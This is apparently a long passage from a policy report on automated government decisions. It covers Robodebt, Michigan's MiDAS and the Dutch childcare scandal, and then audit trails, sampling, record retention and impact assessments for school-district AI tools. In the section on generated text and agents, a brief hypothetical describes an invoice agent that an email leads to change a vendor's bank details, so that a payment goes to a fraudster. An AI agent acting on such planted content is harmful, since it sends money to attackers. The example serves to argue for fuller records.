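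## Automated decisions that failed in other public institutions

Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot that it never widely used. Three government systems did much more harm, although they largely worked as intended. Australia and Michigan used software to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to, and the Netherlands used it to help choose which families to investigate. Courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined these systems far more closely than anyone has examined a school district's software.

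### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. The software compared the income people had reported to the department with tax office records. People reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, so the department used income averaging, which spreads the total evenly across the fortnights.

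Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings, and reports all this correctly. Dividing her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 in earnings while on benefits. Suppose also that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones). The department would conclude that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight and bill her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

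Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it during the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, would have the same annual income and get the same bill, but she would actually owe the money. The annual total is therefore a good reason to ask for payslips but not proof of a debt. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay, and many people who claim benefits for part of a year do so because their pay stopped.

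People could correct the department's figures when it asked them to explain the mismatch, and they could challenge a debt at a tribunal. But to disprove an estimate that no official had confirmed, someone might have to find five-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. Those who appealed often had a good case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous decisions and that several oversight bodies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the rule still applied to everyone else.

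Officials also had warnings from inside the government. According to The New Daily (2023), the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, heard that they had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She found remarkably little interest in the scheme's legality, and dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis. Canberra Daily reported that a watchdog later found that a deputy secretary of a separate department, Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The watchdog did not refer the matter to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

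Australia's Department of Human Services raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The New Daily put the amount it wrongly recovered at over A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. The government also reduced every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging to zero, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Cancelling the debts was much faster than checking them, but the published totals therefore do not show how many people would have owed something on accurate records.

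### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had adopted a similar method two years earlier, in October 2013, when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the system in detail. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not give weekly figures, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, cited as evidence of averaging a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from April to June 2014.

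Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional misrepresentation. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, so it sent claimants a questionnaire. If a claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose any of three multiple-choice explanations, such as "I needed the money", even if they had also answered that they did not intentionally give false information.

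The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, with interest of 1% a month, and the agency could take tax refunds and wages to collect it. Patti Jo Cahoo received a bill for $7,095 in alleged overpayments and another $28,380 in penalties.

Many people may never have seen the questionnaire, because MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, posted notices to online accounts that people no longer used, and kept mailing letters to addresses after earlier ones had come back. Some claimants were also careless. Someone opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. But a claimant's failure to read an email in 2014 is not evidence that they lied on a claim in 2013.

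CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had proposed that the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. It saw their reluctance as a problem, though some of it may have been sound judgement about weak evidence.

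The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings itself, usually at night. Employees could also decide cases, but they used the same decision trees, so an employee who followed the instructions would also find fraud when a questionnaire was missing. In the error-after-review formula, the share of these errors she could catch was close to zero, however attentive she was. Case records could also overstate human involvement. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the system had moved it from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

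Staff who dealt with the consequences had little power to intervene. The head of the unit that collected overpayments could not stop collection proceedings, and her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. Geskey was a defendant, so he had an interest in giving this account, and he later drafted the agency's letter to the federal government defending automated decisions.

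Claimants sued in April 2015. That August, the director turned off automated fraud decisions after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor concluded in November that the agency's practices broke federal law.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman appealed on time against the agency's demand for $19,910, but the hearing office sent the case back and the agency took his tax refund anyway. The agency declared its findings "null and void" in September 2015, three weeks after he sued.

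The state supreme court later held that claimants could seek damages. In January 2024, the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement that about 3,000 of them will share (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In a separate federal case, the agency's supervisors won because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, 2023, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

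### What the 93% and 44% figures mean

Michigan reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 MiDAS findings it had reviewed (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). Articles about MiDAS often say that it was wrong 93% of the time, but that figure comes from this partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* reported in 2016. Dale (2023), then the agency's director, was still citing the 93% seven years after that report.

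The final review covered many more cases and produced a lower figure. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decisions, partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Cases with some staff involvement, interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
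| Computer decisions, final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases referred to an investigator, final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% is therefore correct, but it should be compared with the 85%, because both figures come from the final review. If the 40,195 computer decisions included all of those reviewed in 2016, the reversal rate for the remaining computer decisions was about 74%. WDET's *Levin* reported a reversal rate of more than 90% for findings that people appealed. People who believe they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so that rate cannot represent all findings.

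Some claimants still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The original findings were still seriously wrong, because intent triggered the heavy penalty. The 93% figure therefore should not be read as the share of accused people who had received the correct benefits.

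The gap between 85% and 44% could be evidence that investigators halved the error rate. Suppose the computer passes them 1,000 cases in which 850 of the accusations are false. If the investigators keep all 150 sound accusations and 44% of their final findings are false, they must have reviewed the cases very well, throwing out about 732 of the 850 false accusations, or 86%.

The same gap could appear even if the investigators caught no errors, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and those it referred may have had stronger evidence to begin with. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many accusations the investigators dropped, but the agency's results cover only people who received a fraud penalty.

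The reviewers also overturned every finding that relied on a missing questionnaire, which could have raised the reversal rate for computer decisions even if some of the people involved had lied. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of all the findings might have been fully automated, while its final review classed 64% of the unappealed ones as computer decisions. The two figures must use different definitions, so the boundary between "computer" and "staff" decisions is uncertain.

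Involving staff did not make the fraud findings reliable. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement, or about a third of all the cases the agency had reviewed in that group. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some of the claimants may have worked while claiming. Even so, each of these fraud findings had relied on an average despite an employee's involvement in the case.

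Handing fraud decisions back to staff did not necessarily change the standards. A lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that the agency continued to apply many of the same abusive standards afterward.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands than in Michigan. The Dutch Tax Authority paid working parents a childcare allowance and used a risk-selection model to help decide which applications officials should examine. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor, although nationality has no bearing on whether a parent paid her childminder. Formally, the model only helped select applications for examination, and officials decided what to do about each family.

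The consequences depended on the law and on how officials applied it. Under an all-or-nothing approach, a family that broke one condition could lose the entire allowance. DutchNews (2023) reports that officials wrongly assumed fraud when parents made minor mistakes, such as sending documents late. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that an estimated 26,000 people were treated as deliberate frauds and that many fell into financial and emotional destitution.

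The courts could have softened the law but for years did not. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that a parliamentary committee found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had approved the all-or-nothing approach despite knowing its "disastrous consequences". Parents could appeal, but a judge who accepted the approach would uphold a repayment demand even for a small mistake.

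An invented example helps separate the model's effect from the law's. Suppose that in each of two groups of 10,000 families, 5% make a €500 mistake on a €10,000 allowance. Because of the model, officials check 20% of the first group and 5% of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Families checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Mistakes found | 100 | 25 |
| Repayment if families owe only the €500 | €50,000 | €12,500 |
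| Repayment if they owe the whole allowance | €1,000,000 | €250,000 |

The model makes the first group four times as likely to face a demand, and the law makes each demand 20 times as large. If officials checked families at random, families would still lose €10,000 over a €500 mistake, but the two groups would be affected equally. If the law made demands proportionate to mistakes, most families would avoid ruin, but the discrimination would remain. Neither change would correct the officials' habit of calling mistakes fraud. Because the model leads officials to check the first group four times as often, they would also find four times as many mistakes there, and anyone who forgot the difference in checks might think the model had been right.

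A first parliamentary inquiry established what had happened, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second asked how it could have happened, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), concludes first that wrong choices in making, applying and amending laws laid the basis for much of the misery, and second that the state treated people who made a small mistake as fraudsters. A better algorithm would have done little to fix either problem.

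### What the failures have in common

All three governments treated weak evidence as proof. An average, an unanswered form or a late document can justify asking questions, but it doesn't prove that someone owes money or lied. A school district's payroll office could repeat the Australian mistake. Suppose a classroom aide works 50 hours in one week and 30 in each of the next three, and claims ten hours of overtime. Software that averages her 140 hours over the four weeks would show 35 hours a week and no overtime. The district should check her timesheets before accusing her.

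Making an accusation was also much easier than answering one. A computer could send thousands of letters overnight, while each recipient had to find old records and might need a lawyer. Michigan treated a failure to answer as the evidence of guilt, so it could find someone guilty of fraud over an innocent overpayment because its letter went to an old address. Houston's teachers faced a similar burden when they had to challenge scores they could not recalculate.

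Scale made the damage worse, because a software rule applies to everybody rather than only to the cases one misguided official handles. It should also have made the faults easier to detect. The penalties and interest in Michigan's unemployment fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. An increase that large should have led someone to ask whether fraud had become so common or the agency had changed how it detected fraud.

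People who noticed the problem did object, but they usually could not suspend the system, and the officials with that power did not treat the objections as evidence of a general fault. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging only in individual cases. In a district, if three employees successfully challenge a payroll deduction for the same reason, the finance officer should stop the deductions and look for everyone else the reason applies to. Staff who take the complaints need a way to reach that officer, or each complaint will be treated as an isolated case.

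The Dutch case fits this pattern less well, because the model selected people for investigation but did not issue the demands. It also shows that removing software can leave a harmful process in place. If a district's rule is to dismiss anyone who submits a licence renewal a day late, the rule does much the same harm whether a computer or a clerk checks the date.

### Why famous failures can mislead

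Australia's Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings and heard 115 witnesses. Systems that pay people correctly do not receive inquiries like that, so the three cases are good evidence of how automated decisions can cause harm but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

The shared features have the same limitation. Suppose ten of 1,000 public systems fail disastrously, and inquiries find that all ten relied on a weak proxy. If 300 of the other 990 also relied on one, only about 3% of the systems with weak proxies failed disastrously. Investigators could not learn this from the failures alone. They would also need a sample of ordinary systems, including ones that nobody complained about.

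Hiring tools could also be wrong quite often without causing a scandal. People who received a Robodebt notice knew that the government wanted money, so they could complain, compare notes and sue. A teacher whom software ranks too low gets a rejection or no reply, and she may not know that the district used software.

The failures also do not show that people would have done better without software. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that Michigan's agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of it to people in prison. The pandemic put the agency under exceptional pressure, so this is not a fair test of manual decisions, but it does show that failing to check claims also has a cost. Automated matching suits some of these errors better than it suited fraud. A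 prison record can nearly settle whether someone is eligible, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which a quarterly wage total cannot show.

Manual decisions in Michigan were not especially reliable either. Administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all the cases they heard in the year to September 2016, which began after automated fraud decisions had ended. However, people are most likely to appeal doubtful decisions, and some of these decisions may have dated from the MiDAS period. A direct comparison of staff and software would be better evidence. AI interviewers did well in one such comparison in the Philippines, though that was private recruitment and people made the final choice.

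Benefit enforcement also differs from most of what districts do. A benefits agency can demand repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of them short of money, and can add penalties and seize wages. A vendor that loses a school contract usually has lawyers and can protest the award, and a rejected job applicant does not owe the district money. Districts come closest to the Australian and Michigan cases when they recover overpaid salaries or use a score to dismiss someone. They should be most reluctant to act on an unchecked estimate in those situations.

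## Records that let a decision be checked

In Michigan, timestamps cast doubt on an agency witness's conclusion that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's fraud case. A district that says its staff make the decisions may need similar evidence. An audit trail provides it by recording the inputs, system version, output, human action and reasons, so that someone else can reconstruct the decision.

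### An entry for one applicant

The invented entry below concerns a science teacher whose chemistry licence the screening software missed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Applicant 0417, chemistry teacher |
| Data used | Résumé and form received 2 March, original copies kept. Parsed fields: "licence: none found" |
| System | Screening tool 4.2, with the model's exact version. Prompt version 7, rubric version 3 |
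| Settings | Names removed, each application scored separately, randomness at its lowest setting |
| Output | 58 out of 100, including 0 of 25 points for the licence |
| Cut-off | 70, set by the human resources director on 20 February |
| Reviewer | M. Ortiz, 9 March. Opened the file at 10:02, recorded "interview" at 10:07, saw the score at 10:08, closed the file at 10:12 |
| Action | Override: moved to the interview list |
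| Reason | "Licence is in the sidebar on page 2. I confirmed it on the state register." |
| Later correction | 12 March: vendor confirmed that the parser skips sidebars. Staff rescored all 240 applications. This applicant rose to 83, and three others passed the cut-off |

A colleague who opens this entry a year later can find the cause of the low score in a couple of minutes. The résumé lists a licence that the parsed fields omit, and the licence is worth 25 points, the difference between 58 and 83. Ortiz also recorded his judgement a minute before he saw the score, so the score cannot have influenced it.

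The last field matters most to the other applicants, because one override led staff to find a fault that had also kept three of them off the interview list.

Most districts already keep a record of final approval, such as a principal's signature on a shortlist of applicants. The signature looks the same whether or not the principal read the applicants' files. Applicants below the cut-off are not on the list, so nobody signs off on their rejection. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns companies against offering an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what authority they have, what triggers an intervention, how problems are escalated and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

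### Generated text and agents

The record of a decision made by a fixed rule can be short, since anyone with the rule and the data can work out the result. Generated text depends on everything the model received, including any instructions the vendor adds to what staff type, so the district needs a record of the full prompt and any documents or passages the software retrieved. In the Veterans Affairs review, a stored copy of each prompt would have made it obvious that the model had received only the opening pages of the contracts.

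An agent's record also has to include its intermediate actions. Suppose an invoice agent reads an email, changes a vendor's bank details and queues a payment of $48,000. A finance officer approves the payment, and the money goes to a fraudster. The invoice, the amount and the approval would all look normal. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need the email, a record of the agent changing the account number, and the permission that allowed the change. Darapaneni and colleagues propose linked records of the source data, retrieval, recommendation, decision, action and effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

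ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on AI logging that the international standards body ISO lists as under publication, may make such records more uniform. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It includes failed operations, retries and fallbacks, but does not impose a fixed format.

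Vendors also change their products. If average scores fall in October, a district that has not recorded the model's version cannot tell whether the applicants were weaker or the vendor had switched models. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework for federal agencies and other entities. Experts at the forum that informed it recommended giving outside assessors the change logs, the test results and a copy of the model or its code. A district that rents its software can provide the logs and test results only if its contract secures them, and it will rarely have a copy of the model or code.

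### Reproducing a score and checking it

With the same data, versions and settings, a technician can rerun the system and see whether it gives the same output. GAO asks organisations to document their tests so that auditors can reasonably reproduce the results. A rerun can expose an altered record or an undisclosed model change, but it cannot show that the output was right. In the sample entry, the parser would have missed the sidebar every time, so each rerun would have produced the same score of 58.

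A different problem is that language models often give different outputs when rerun on the same input. An applicant might score 71 on the first run and 68 on the second. Both scores may be fair, but with a cut-off of 70, the difference determines whether anyone reads her file. If ten reruns put her above the cut-off six times, the district knows it is choosing between applicants like her partly by chance.

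To check whether an output was right, someone has to compare it with evidence from outside the system, such as a licence register or a signed price sheet. A district can still do this after the vendor has retired the model if it kept the original documents. Houston's teachers could neither reproduce nor check their scores. A district that cannot store everything should prioritize the original evidence and the reviewer's reasons over the means of rerunning old software.

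The model's own explanation can leave out what changed the decision, as Karvonen and Marks found. The district should store the explanation because a reviewer may have relied on it, but it is not evidence of what caused the score.

### Override rates

The easiest thing to calculate from the entries is how often reviewers depart from the software. The table applies the earlier formula for error after review to four invented districts.

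| Override rate | System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 50% | 19.4% | 20% |

In the first two districts, reviewers override 2% of outputs, but one has good software and careful reviewers, while the other has bad software and reviewers who miss nearly all of its errors. In the two districts with a 20% rate, one group of reviewers corrects a poor system's mistakes, while the other overturns a good system's correct outputs. A board that set a target for overrides, high or low, could not know whether it was encouraging careful or poor review.

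Comparisons between reviewers are more useful if the office assigns files at random. If Ortiz then overrides 12% and a colleague 1%, the difference is unlikely to come from the applicants. To find out whose judgement is better, a supervisor can read some files that each accepted and some that each overrode, without knowing who did what.

Override rates by group can reveal the kind of selective adherence that appeared in the Dutch experiments. Suppose reviewers override the software to advance 12 of 150 low-scoring applicants from one group and three of 150 from another. Chance alone would seldom produce that gap. The software may have made more mistakes about the first group, or the reviewers may have given it more benefit of the doubt. Reading a sample of the low-scoring applications they did not advance would help distinguish between these explanations.

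This comparison requires demographic data that reviewers should not see. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, but any form that collects it must be separate or detachable from the application. An analyst can match the two sets of records by applicant number after the decisions are made.

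Time per file is better evidence that a reviewer didn't read an application than that she did. Nobody reads twelve pages in eight seconds, but an application left open for eight minutes may also have gone unread. A quick decision can still be sound, for example when an applicant plainly lacks a required licence. It helps to record whether the reviewer opened the résumé, and whether she did so before or after seeing the AI's score.

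### Sampling and the rule of three

To estimate how many mistakes remain after review, the district can draw completed cases at random and have someone check them thoroughly. If the checker finds no errors, a rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level:

upper bound ≈ 3 / number of cases checked

The rule follows from the probability that a random sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ for a sample of n cases, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. For example, if 1% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

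| Random cases checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 60 | About 5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 hours |

If a checker finds no errors in a sample of 60 decisions, that result is still compatible with one wrong decision in 20. If the checker finds one error in 300 decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%.

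The rule assumes that the checker recognises every error. A checker who notices only half of them, and finds none in 300 cases, can rule out only error rates above 2%. The bound also applies to the whole pool, not to each group within it. If 30 of the 300 applicants are over 60, the sample can rule out only error rates above about 10% for them. Rejected applicants may also make up a small part of a general sample, so a district should draw a separate sample of them.

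Seeded errors, the test files with known mistakes described earlier, measure how well reviewers catch mistakes rather than how accurate the finished decisions are. By the same arithmetic, reviewers who catch all 20 seeded errors could still be missing as many as one in seven errors. The log should mark test files so that analysts can exclude them from the statistics. Its correction field is a good source of new test files. For example, a résumé with a licence in the sidebar would be a realistic test because the software has already misread one.

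### How long to keep the records

Employment law already requires districts to keep many of these records. A federal rule, in FindLaw's January 2025 text, requires school districts to keep hiring records for two years after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. Once someone files a discrimination charge, the district must keep every relevant record, including the application forms and test papers of other candidates for the same job, until the case ends.

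States can go further. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Recruitment Records Need to Be Kept by Local Governments?* (2024) gives a retention period of three years after recruitment ends for unsuccessful applications and all applicants' screening records. California's rules, in effect since 1 October 2025, require four years, according to California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules cover public employers, and the records include selection criteria and "automated-decision system data", which means the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customise it for the employer. A company that screens applicants on a district's behalf also counts as an employer, so it may have to keep records too.

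The European Union sets a shorter minimum period for keeping logs. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant modifications and monitor how the system operates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that this duty applies to these systems from 2 December 2027. *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19* sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems.

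The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could pass before a rejected applicant learns that software scored her. Article 12 of the Act specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A recruitment tool could probably comply with the article without storing a reviewer's reasons. The Act does not bind American districts, but vendors that sell in Europe will have to build logging into their products, and districts can ask for the same feature.

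Advice on prompts is less consistent. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* treats prompts and outputs as records when North Carolina officials use AI in their work. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* also treats them as records when officials do the work on a personal account. But MRSC, a non-profit that advises local governments in Washington State, compares a log of prompts to a browser history, which staff may delete when they no longer need it.

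The comparison suits an employee who asks a chatbot for ideas, but not a prompt that scores 400 applicants, because that prompt serves the same purpose as a rubric. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) bases retention on a record's content and function, which is a better test because it separates these two cases. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission similarly advises agencies to classify the final product by its purpose, whether or not AI helped to make it. That advice determines how long to keep the list of applicants to interview, but it doesn't cover the prompt and scores used to produce the list.

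The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which applies to federal agencies, says that an audit trail becomes a record when an agency captures and uses it for official business, such as an investigation, so an unused trail probably is not a record. A district that copied this approach could delete a log in May because nobody had used it, then receive a complaint in June. A district would be safer if staff classified records of screening, dismissal and bid scoring when they set up the tool. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) suggests three categories (transitory material, working drafts and records that support decisions), along with a named custodian and a minimum standard for logging.

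Keeping everything also carries risks. Washington's archivists call it "a strategy for chaos", and a store of résumés and reviewers' comments would be valuable to a thief. Route Fifty's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reports that hackers obtained students' names and dates of birth in a 2024 breach of PowerSchool, and that New York City's Education Department did not learn of the breach until January 2025. A district can reduce the harm by storing names separately from the decision log, limiting who can match the two, and deleting both once the legal retention period has ended and no dispute is pending.

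### Requests from the public and the rights of staff

A log that is good enough for an auditor will also interest journalists. A newspaper might ask for every prompt and score from a search for a new principal. Some applicants will be working in other districts and may not have told their employers they applied. The district could release the prompt, the rubric, the cut-off and the number of people above and below it, and withhold names and files where the law allows. But if only four people applied, local readers might identify them from their scores alone.

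The law on such requests is still developing. Choi (2026) writes in *Public Records Act Meets AI* that recent requests may soon test whether California agencies must disclose their prompts and outputs. Vendors may also object that a prompt or scoring method is a trade secret. A district has a stronger case for releasing what its own staff wrote and the results of its own tests. It could let an independent auditor examine the vendor's material under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings, though applicants would have to trust the auditor.

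A log that shows Ortiz spent ten minutes on a file also records his working day minute by minute, so reviewers have their own interest in how the district uses it. A union may reasonably object if the district introduces the log to check software and then uses it to discipline staff, and a labour agreement may restrict such monitoring or require the district to negotiate first. Logs can easily be used for a second purpose. The National Archives gives the example of a security department that captures an employee's AI audit trail to investigate misuse.

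Using these records to discipline staff could also make them less reliable. Staff who fear a complaint about short review times can leave files open longer, and those who fear questions about overriding the AI can stop doing it. The district and the union could agree to report review times and override rates by team, and to look at individuals only when there is evidence of serious misconduct. In a district with one reviewer, team figures would still describe that person alone, so the agreement would have to limit how the figures are used instead.

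### Public audits so far

No district or state auditor appears to have published a test of whether AI decision records were complete enough to reconstruct a decision, though some school audits have covered related topics. Georgia's state auditors studied AI in schools, but The Georgia Sun's *Most Georgia teachers use AI to prepare for class* describes a survey of more than 13,000 teachers about classroom use. Chalkbeat's *Gaps in student data privacy policies* reports that New York's comptroller found the city's schools did not clearly understand what student data they collected or who could see it. That finding concerns privacy, but a district that does not know who can open a file would also struggle to show who reviewed it.

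Washington's State Auditor has examined the non-AI software that divides state money among school districts. Shoreline Area News (2026) reports that this was the first audit of the system's processes and programming, and that the system's core is 17 years old and relies on eight feeder systems. The state allocated $30 billion to public education in the 2023–25 budget. Auditors can evidently inspect a program as well as the payments it produces, but it may be a long time before they do.

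The nearest parallel to automated approval is in Arizona, where the education department began automatically approving every school-voucher purchase under $2,000 to clear a backlog of 89,000 purchases. The state superintendent promised risk-based audits afterwards. Kiowa County Press' *Audit find Arizona's universal school voucher oversight is 'haphazard,' riddled with gaps* reports that the department processed almost 2.3 million of these purchases, worth more than $654 million, between December 2024 and January 2026. The state's auditor general found that none of the department's methods for choosing which transactions to check used a comprehensive risk assessment.

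Random sampling alone would not have been enough at that scale. Even if a random sample of 300 had contained no improper purchases, there could still have been about 23,000 overall. Sampling by risk finds more of the serious ones, but it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate because it concentrates on suspicious cases. Arizona needed both methods, and so would a district that lets software pay its invoices.

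An auditor could test a district's AI records using a routine method. The Florida Auditor General's *DeSoto County District School Board* (2026) reports as its first finding that "District records did not demonstrate" that eight school resource officers had completed a requirement. The auditors did not have to prove that the officers had failed to complete it. Similarly, an auditor could choose 60 rejected applicants at random and ask the district for the data, score, cut-off and reviewer's action for each. If the district could not produce these, its records would not demonstrate that a person had made the decision.

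## Impact assessments before a system is used

In an impact assessment, staff document a system's purpose, risks and safeguards before the district uses it, and update the document afterwards. This happens earlier than an audit of rejected applicants' records, which comes too late to get any of them an interview. Of the procedures governments now use, impact assessment is probably the closest to Green's proposal that an institution should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it.

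For a school district, a good assessment would answer nine questions:

- What problem should the system solve, and how will staff know whether it has?
- What else could solve it, including carrying on without a system?
- Whom does it affect, including people who may never learn of it?
- What data does it use, and how reliable are they?
- What does each kind of error cost, and who bears the cost?
- What can the human reviewer see and change?
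- How can someone challenge a decision?
- Who will monitor the results, and how often?
- What result would make the district stop using it?

The second and last questions are the most likely to prevent or end a bad purchase. Canada's federal questionnaire, the best-developed example, is weak on both. Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials must state whether they considered non-automated alternatives and, if so, why they preferred automation. They then choose from a list of consequences of not deploying the system. Apart from "other", every option is negative: no service, delays, excessive costs, lower quality or missed targets. The questionnaire also covers monitoring, but it doesn't require officials to name a result that would lead them to switch the system off.

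### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an assessment and release the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that only assist an official, and the guide's examples include an AI tool that filters résumés for interview. A department must therefore complete the assessment even if a person makes the final decision.

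The directive does not cover systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria. An agency could have argued that Robodebt's averaging was only a calculation and therefore exempt.

The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which fall into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
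| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation: 10 points for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias testing and privacy protection. The tool turns the answers into a level in three steps:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
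2. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, or 62 points out of 77, it deducts 15% from the raw score. With 61 points, it deducts nothing.
3. It expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum impact score, which determines the level.

The last column below comes from Appendix C of the directive, which sets the requirements for each level.

| Level | Percentage | Approximate points | Who may make the final decision |
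|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | The system or a person |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | The system or a person |
| III, high | 51–75% | 86–127 | A person |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | A person |

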